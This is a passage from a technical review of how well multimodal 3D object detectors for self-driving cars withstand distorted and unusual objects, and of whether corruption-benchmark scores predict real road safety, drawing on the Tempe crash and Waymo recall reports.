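The network was trained only on clean data, so its results do not come from training on the test distortions. Averaged over all the corruptions, it keeps 81.7% of its clean mAP, compared with 77.4% for BEVFusion. Its clean score is also 1 point higher, which accounts for part of its lead in the table. It is clearly more robust to LiDAR jitter, losing 7.6 points where BEVFusion loses 10.9. When both sensors are affected, it loses 16.7 points, only slightly less than BEVFusion's 17.7, and under camera blur its loss is no smaller than BEVFusion's.

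Ding and colleagues did not test scale, shear or rotation. The design should help most when one sensor is more reliable than the other, which is less likely when the object itself has changed.

### Pretrained vision models

Another approach replaces the detector's image network with one trained on far more varied pictures. *RoboFusion* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes internal image features from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on 11 million images to outline objects. RoboFusion does not use the outlines.

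The researchers first adapted SAM to driving. They added artificial snow, rain, fog or strong sunlight to street images, hid 75% of each image, and trained the network to reconstruct the clean original. In the finished detector, LiDAR depth is added to the image features, and a wavelet transform separates coarse structure from fine detail. For two neighbouring values a and b, the transform calculates

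coarse = (a + b) / √2, fine = (a − b) / √2

If a = 10 and noise raises b from 12 to 20, the fine part changes from −1.4 to −7.1. The network can learn to give less weight to such jumps. This works better for speckled images than for scaled cars, because scaling leaves the cars' surfaces as smooth as before.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the design into RoboDistill in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. RoboDistill's pretraining covers all the benchmark's distortion types instead of only the four weather types. The model also uses knowledge distillation, in which the LiDAR branch learns to match the class probabilities of the image branch (the "teacher").

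The teacher's raw scores are divided by 4 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Raw scores of 8 for car, 4 for truck and 0 for pedestrian would normally give 98%, 2% and almost 0%. After the division they give 67%, 24% and 9%, so the LiDAR branch also learns that the object resembles a truck more than a pedestrian. The teacher has less influence when its confidence is low, but it still passes on errors it makes with high confidence.

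On KITTI-C, both systems build on Focals Conv. These are the scores for cars:

| | Focals Conv | RoboFusion | RoboDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.88 | 88.04 | 88.11 |
| Shear | 45.77 | 55.42 | 61.32 |
| Scale | about 69.5 | 74.23 | 76.21 |
| Rotation | 77.76 | 79.81 | 81.23 |
| Moving-object distortion | 49.14 | 49.30 | 53.22 |
| Image blur | 81.08 | 84.17 | 86.56 |

RoboDistill scores 15.6 points higher than Focals Conv under shear but only 2.2 points higher on clean data, so most of the improvement is in robustness as KITTI-C measures it. RoboDistill still loses 11.9 points under scaling and 6.9 under rotation, more than any of the LiDAR-only detectors that Dong and colleagues tested.

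The nuScenes-C results include versions of RoboDistill with only one sensor:

| | BEVFusion | RoboFusion | RoboDistill | RoboDistill, LiDAR only | RoboDistill, camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.45 | 69.91 | 70.52 | 65.08 | 53.27 |
| Shear | 60.72 | 62.33 | 64.10 | 64.03 | 48.23 |
| Scale | 64.57 | 65.47 | 64.99 | 64.01 | 52.01 |
| Rotation | 65.13 | 65.37 | 66.90 | 64.19 | 51.87 |
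| Moving-object distortion | 51.63 | 54.32 | 58.94 | 57.09 | 47.44 |
| Image blur | 64.74 | 67.21 | 68.91 | not tested | 52.23 |

Adding the camera to LiDAR raises RoboDistill's score by 5.4 points on clean data but by less than 0.1 under shear. Under scaling, the fused version loses 5.5 points, while the LiDAR-only and camera-only versions each lose little more than 1. The two inputs may have conflicted, which would happen if the test program enlarged a car in the image and shrank it in the point cloud.

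The nuScenes version of RoboDistill builds on TransFusion and scores slightly higher under scaling. It isn't more robust to scaling, though, because scaling lowers its score by more than twice TransFusion's 2.3 points. It is more robust to the moving-object distortion, losing 11.6 points compared with TransFusion's 15.4.

RoboDistill's scores under errors in correcting for the recording car's own movement look unreliable. They are identical on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, although KITTI-C has no test for these errors.

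The full RoboDistill also processes only 3 frames a second on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, so a car at 15 m/s travels 5 m between results. A smaller version processes 5.8 frames a second and scores at most about 2 points lower in the tests above.

### Practising on the test

RoboFusion and RoboDistill both trained on distortions that KITTI-C and nuScenes-C use as tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers not to do this with their own benchmark.

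Song, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary SAM with the version pretrained on artificial weather:

| KITTI-C distortion | In the pretraining? | Ordinary SAM | Adapted SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | yes | 57.43 | 80.68 |
| Rain | yes | 54.27 | 81.68 |
| Fog | yes | 68.81 | 81.67 |
| Sunlight | yes | 82.07 | 83.48 |
| Fewer LiDAR points | no | 84.21 | 84.71 |
| Missing groups of LiDAR points | no | 83.04 | 84.17 |
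| LiDAR crosstalk | no | 84.06 | 84.12 |

RoboFusion's large gains are all on distortions used in its pretraining. This is only weak evidence that the gains depend on that pretraining, because the other three distortions affect only LiDAR and do little damage, so a better image network has little to repair. The moving-object distortion is a better test because it changes the image, does severe damage and was not in the pretraining. On this distortion, RoboFusion scores 49.30 and Focals Conv 49.14, so the benefit apparently did not carry over.

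RoboDistill, which was trained on the benchmark's other distortions, improves on RoboFusion by 3.9 points under the moving-object distortion and 5.9 under shear. But its design also differs from RoboFusion's, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from that training.

Training a network to reconstruct original images from distorted ones could even teach it the wrong behavior when the distortion changes an object's shape or size, because the network learns to turn an enlarged car back into a normal one. KITTI-C probably keeps the original boxes as labels, so a detector would score better for doing this. But on a road, a car that looks unusually large may really be large, and the detector should report its true size.

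A fairer test would leave one distortion, such as scale, out of the pretraining and then measure performance on it. It would also update the labels to fit the altered objects.

### Whether robustness follows clean accuracy

Dong and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores also tend to score higher on distorted data, as Michaelis and colleagues had found for 2D detectors. Li, Wang and colleagues report that more accurate detectors tend to be less robust, at least among those that use voxels. The disagreement is largely about what to measure. Here are the car results of Li, Wang and colleagues, with the last two columns calculated from the first two:

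| Detector | Clean AP | Points lost | Share lost | AP left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BtcDet | 87.32 | 12.21 | 14.0% | 75.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 86.77 | 11.49 | 13.2% | 75.28 |
| SE-SSD | 86.44 | 11.17 | 12.9% | 75.27 |
| VoTr-TSD | 86.39 | 10.60 | 12.3% | 75.79 |
| SECOND | 83.67 | 10.39 | 12.4% | 73.28 |
| PointRCNN | 82.82 | 11.64 | 14.1% | 71.18 |
| CenterPoint | 82.14 | 10.09 | 12.3% | 72.05 |
| VoTr-SSD | 81.04 | 10.42 | 12.9% | 70.62 |

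The four most accurate detectors lose almost the same share of their clean score as the other four, 13.1% compared with 12.9%. They look less robust in absolute terms, losing 11.4 points on average compared with 10.6, mostly because they start with higher scores. A 13% loss is 11.3 points for a detector that starts at 87 and 10.7 points for one that starts at 82. The four most accurate detectors also still have the four highest scores after distortion.

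For these detectors, better accuracy on clean data raises the score on distorted data but does not make the detector noticeably more or less robust. An engineer who wants the most detections on distorted data should still choose one of the accurate detectors.

Clean accuracy is a much poorer predictor of accuracy under any single distortion. In tests by Song, Zhang and colleagues, LoGoNet, a fusion detector from 2023, scores 85.04 on clean KITTI data, close to Focals Conv's 85.88. Under the moving-object distortion, Focals Conv averages 49.14 and LoGoNet 14.44. LoGoNet scores 58.89 at the lowest severity, 12.78 at the next, and less than 1 at the other three.

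## From a test score to safety on the road

Researchers test detectors under object noise in the hope of making cars safer. But a higher score means a safer car only if four premises hold:

1. The distortions resemble the ways in which real objects vary.
2. People can still recognise the distorted objects, and the labels still fit them.
3. Detectors that do well on the distortions also do well on real unusual objects.
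4. Better perception changes how the car drives.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but mostly with bad weather or ordinary traffic.

### Do the distortions resemble real variation?

Li, Wang and colleagues checked the realism of their simulated snow and fog. They trained one network to recognise snow in real LiDAR scans and another to recognise fog, then tested both on KITTI scenes, apparently using each scene once with simulated weather and once without. The snow network classified 97.13% correctly and the fog network 92.60%. The fog network had reached only 80% on real scans, so the simulated fog may be more obvious than real fog. Rain affected the scans too little for this method, so the researchers compared real and simulated rain by eye.

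They did nothing similar for scale, shear, rotation or free-form deformation. They cite earlier work on vintage cars and bending pedestrians as a reason to run the test, but that doesn't show that the distortions closely resemble either one. Nobody seems to have checked this since. An equivalent check would be to scan real vintage cars, train a network to tell them from ordinary cars, and measure whether it also picks out the deformed cars. Scale has the best support of the four distortions, because the size differences between German and American cars are at least as large as the simulated ones.

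Dong and colleagues compared simulated weather with real weather on nuScenes. Their results for rain show how far a plausible simulation can miss. These are mAP scores:

| Detector | Input | Real sunny scenes | Simulated rain | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 27.60 | 27.71 | 27.12 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.00 | 56.08 | 54.20 |
| FCOS3D | camera | 23.88 | 13.00 | 23.18 |
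| DETR3D | camera | 34.33 | 20.39 | 36.25 |
| BEVFormer | camera | 41.02 | 24.97 | 43.95 |
| BEVFusion | both | 67.20 | 66.13 | 68.71 |

For LiDAR, simulated and real rain have fairly similar effects. For camera-only detectors, simulated rain removes about 40 to 45% of the score, while real rain removes almost nothing. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of making realistic images. Another likely reason is that nuScenes contains plenty of rain, so the detectors had already trained on real rain.

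Image warping could exaggerate the camera losses under scale and rotation in the same way, but the table has no real-world results to compare them with.

### Can people still recognise the object?

Dong and colleagues say they adjusted the severities so that people could still detect the objects. They describe this as a data quality check and report no experiment with human viewers. They name two exceptions, which can both delete all of an object's LiDAR points. They considered excluding objects with no remaining points from scoring but kept them, because a fusion detector can still find them in the image.

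The detector has to do much more than notice that an object is there. A person can easily spot a car under strong shear but could outline it carefully and still fail the KITTI rule, because the label probably kept its original shape.

Without a human score for comparison, it is unclear how much of a drop reflects a weakness in the detector and how much no observer could avoid. Researchers could measure this by asking annotators to draw boxes around the distorted objects, then scoring those boxes as if they came from a detector. If people scored 60 under the strongest shear, a detector that also scored 60 would have little room to improve.

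### Do the scores predict performance on real unusual objects?

The obvious test is to run a dozen detectors on both the distortions and real unusual objects, then compare the two rankings. No one seems to have done this for object noise, but the published results allow two rough substitutes.

Three LiDAR detectors appear both in KITTI-C and in the tests on CrashD, the simulated set of damaged and rare cars. The next table uses KITTI-C scores at the "easy" level, since the cars in CrashD are also close and unobstructed:

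| Detector | KITTI, clean | KITTI-C, scale | KITTI-C, shear | CrashD, ordinary crashed cars | CrashD, rare intact cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 87.75 | 80.57 | 45.06 | 43.67 | 34.14 |
| SECOND | 90.53 | 81.84 | 47.80 | 56.74 | 41.85 |
| Part-A² | 91.68 | 86.80 | 37.86 | 63.25 | 74.03 |

The scale test ranks the detectors in the same order as CrashD, but so does the clean score, so the scale test adds no information here. The shear test ranks Part-A² last, although it is the best of the three on both crashed and rare cars. An engineer who chose a detector by its shear score would have rejected the one that performs best on odd shapes. Although this comparison covers only three detectors, the two teams may have used different training runs, and CrashD is itself simulated, it is about the closest available check on the shear test's validity, and the shear test fails it.

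The rain results cover ten detectors in both simulated and real rain. The detectors rank in exactly the same order on clean nuScenes data as in real rain. Simulated rain predicts that order slightly less well. It places BEVFormer below PointPillars (24.97 to 27.71), but in real rain BEVFormer scores higher (43.95 to 27.12). Dong and colleagues conclude that the detectors' relative performance is consistent between simulated and real rain. That is roughly true among detectors with the same sensors, but not between camera and LiDAR detectors.

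The tests give repeatable results. SECOND, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN appear in both KITTI-based benchmarks, which different teams built. In both, PV-RCNN's score drops least under scale and under shear, followed by SECOND and then PointRCNN. So the scores don't just reflect one team's code, though the tests could still be measuring something other than safety on the road.

There is little reason to expect a detector's score under scaling to predict how well it detects novel objects. CenterPoint loses a larger share of its score under scaling than BEVFusion does, but both score zero on OpenAD's novel classes.

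### When does a perception error change what the car does?

Many perception errors have no consequences. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that misses a vehicle in the lane to its left, or mistakes it for a pedestrian. If the car is going straight, its path may not change. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of how attacks on sensors spread through a driving system, states more generally that an error can reach the planner only if it alters something the planner uses, such as whether an obstacle exists, where it is or what class it has.

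The direction of an error also matters. If a lorry is 30 m ahead, estimates of 28 m and 32 m count as equally good under the nuScenes distance rule, but the first makes the car brake a little early and the second makes it brake late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) trains detectors to avoid the more dangerous errors. The extra training improved both safety-critical detection and standard accuracy, and applying it to end-to-end driving models lowered their collision rate. These results are good evidence that better perception can make driving safer, at least for the ordinary traffic in nuScenes, and they suggest that the kind of errors removed matters more than the number.

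The harm from a perception failure also depends on where it happens, but benchmarks of object noise weight every scene equally. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a car that switches between fast and slow driving, on open stretches and at intersections. The same probability of a perception failure did more harm on the open road when driving was fast, and more harm at intersections when it was slow. A developer with a limited budget should therefore improve recognition on motorways first.

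Some newer measures are meant to include such consequences in the score. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes rating each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a resulting collision. The calculation uses recorded data, so it requires few resources, but a recording does not change in response to an error. In a simulation or on a road, the car replans several times a second and may correct an early mistake before it matters.

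Vassilev and colleagues use a simpler criterion for stop signs. They average the confidence of several detectors and check whether the average passes a threshold while the car still has room to stop. At 30 mph (48 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. A system that first recognises the sign at 40 m therefore leaves enough room to stop on dry asphalt but not on wet, although its average precision may be the same in both conditions. This criterion would also suit unusual objects, because the distance at which a detector first reliably detects an overturned lorry is a better measure of safety than its average precision on lorries turned by 10 degrees.

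### The missing driving test

Li, Liu and colleagues call the difference between an error in one component and an effect on the whole car the "AI-to-system semantic gap". They set out to close it by testing both, but they do so separately. They test the detectors FCOS3D and PGD on recorded images with object noise, and neither detector steers a car. Their driving tests use different software and different hazards in the CARLA simulator.

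One group of driving tests uses eight typical pre-crash situations, such as an obstacle ahead or an unprotected left turn. Three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, collided in an average of 25%, 63% and 75% of these runs. The other group adds a vehicle that tries to cause a crash. This vehicle raised the collision rate of CARLA's rule-based autopilot from 1% to 17% on one map and from 0% to 21% on another. Both groups test difficult traffic situations, but neither includes objects that are stretched, slanted, rotated or blurred, so the results don't show whether FCOS3D's large loss under scaling would cause collisions.

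The closest substitute is a test in which Luo and colleagues edited hazards into recorded scenes, but its planners could not replan and some of the hazards were familiar road users.

A full test need not simulate every pixel. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes perception error models, which replace the detector with a statistical description of its mistakes:

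perceived world = true world + error

The paper concentrates on two kinds of error, missed detections and noisy measurements, and object noise causes both. A sofa in the lane may go undetected, and an unusually tall car leads to a wrong distance estimate from a camera image. Researchers could measure these errors on unusual objects once and then use them in thousands of simulated drives.

### Why tracking and spare sensors help less with unusual objects

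A driving system can recover from a detector's mistake in several ways. A tracker links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory when the detector briefly loses it. *SoK* also lists comparisons between sensors, comparisons with the map, and fallback rules that stop the car when something seems wrong.

These safeguards work best when errors are random, but errors caused by object noise often aren't. Suppose two detectors each find 80% of the objects in any given frame. The first misses objects at random, so the chance that it misses the same object in five frames running is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The second always finds four of five equally common kinds of object and never finds the fifth. Tracking fills in the first detector's misses, but it can't recover objects that the second never detects, even though both detectors have the same recall.

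An overturned lorry stays overturned as the car approaches. Its appearance changes with distance and angle, which gives the detector some new chances to recognise it, but misses will be far more correlated from frame to frame than they are for ordinary traffic. A perception error model has to include this correlation, because if it draws errors independently for each frame, the simulated car will recover much too easily.

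A second sensor helps less when both sensors tend to miss the same objects. If the camera and the LiDAR each miss 10% of objects independently, both miss only 1%. But an unusual shape can be hard for both to recognize, and a thin object produces few camera pixels and few LiDAR points.

The remaining safeguard is to brake for any obstacle, named or not. A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen without it.

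### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle is in an unusual state, so the case fits the definition of object noise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph during the approach, so it was roughly 100 to 110 m away when the system detected her. By the formula Vassilev and colleagues use, a car at 45 mph on a dry road needs about 48 m to stop, so the system detected her well before it had to brake.

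Uber's system classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the end but never predicted her path correctly. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the investigators, who explained that the changing classifications prevented a correct prediction. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the system recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds and little more than 20 m remained. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show.

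This is the clearest case in which trouble recognising an object contributed to a death, though the wrong label would not have led to a collision without several other failures. If the software had extrapolated the woman's movement regardless of how it classified her, it might well have braked in time.

Detection scores would describe the failure poorly. Under the nuScenes rules, a well-placed box labeled "car" counts as one missed pedestrian and one false car, just as if the detector had missed the woman entirely and reported a car where there was none. AP also doesn't account for a label that keeps changing from frame to frame, which was the main problem here.

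### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, of a safety defect. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and usually fixes them with new software, so its recall reports are useful mainly for learning what caused the defects.

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car ran into the pickup, and a few minutes later so did a second one. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 cars, the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The report mentions no failure to detect the pickup. Even a perfect bounding box with the correct heading would not have helped much, because the pickup wasn't travelling in the direction it faced. All the cars run much the same software, so an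 object that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in another, as the second collision shows.

In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a crash: a pole within the road and in the car's intended path, no hard road edge beside it on the map, nothing else nearby for the car to avoid, and a low "damage score" for the pole from the perception system. The system had apparently detected the pole but underestimated the damage a collision would do. Object-noise benchmarks do not measure how well a system estimates that damage. Philip Koopman, who writes on vehicle safety, asked in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) how reviews, simulation and road tests had missed such a score for poles.

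Collisions with chains and gates come closest to a detection problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars and 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but doesn't give the number for each cause. With the focal length used in earlier examples, a chain 3 cm thick is only about two pixels thick in the image at 20 m.

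Waymo's update reached the whole fleet by late December 2024 and, according to the company, made such collisions much less likely, but some still happened. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11297* describes a Waymo car that drove into a chain in Phoenix at 5 mph in April 2025. Two more hit chains in nearby Tempe that spring, at 2 and 4 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10631* and *Report 30270-10891*.

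### Incidents in 2026

The 2026 recalls concern whole situations more than single objects. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping, so the fault was in the car's response rather than its perception.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or given priority to avoiding other hazards, or done both. Traffic cones are ordinary objects with their own class in nuScenes. A detector could box every cone correctly and earn a perfect score while the car's software still failed to recognise that the row of cones closed the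 lane.

The problem returned in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after a software update meant to reduce the risk. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and days later the company issued two more recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. A police officer directing traffic is a familiar object, but a box labelled "pedestrian" does not record what the officer is signalling.

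School buses are a similar case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights but set off again too early. The cars had evidently recognised the bus. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it.

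Recognition may be more directly involved in the crashes of another company, Avride. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of cars running its software, and in some of them the car hit a stationary object that partly blocked the lane. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* gives no cause for those collisions, and Avride's recall in August concerned lane changes and merging.

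Failure to recognize a single unusual object is therefore a possible cause of several of these incidents, but it hasn't been shown to be the sole cause of any. More often, the car detected the object but misjudged its movement, hardness or meaning. The sample is biased because companies and regulators record collisions and traffic violations, not objects that cars avoided. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that higher scores on scale and shear tests would have prevented many of these incidents.

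### What crash statistics can and cannot settle

Waymo's overall record is much better than this list suggests. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Li, Liu and colleagues object that safety reports by companies such as Waymo and Tesla are biased, because the cars mostly meet common and simple situations. Human drivers mostly meet simple situations too, so this is a weak objection to the overall comparison. It is a better objection to using the figure as evidence about unusual objects, which are so rare that a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. The collisions with the pickup, the utility pole and the chains injured nobody, so they would not count as injury crashes.

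### What the safety standard and regulators ask

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, for instance because a detector has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry. Developers must look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from known conditions, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard does not list unusual objects or set a minimum detection score. Developers may present results on distorted objects as evidence, but they must then show that the results are relevant to the road, which again depends on the four premises.

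US regulators act mostly after something has gone wrong, through crash reports and recalls. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended requiring companies to submit a safety self-assessment, then voluntary, before testing on public roads. States can also restrict where self-driving cars may drive, as California did with its freeways.
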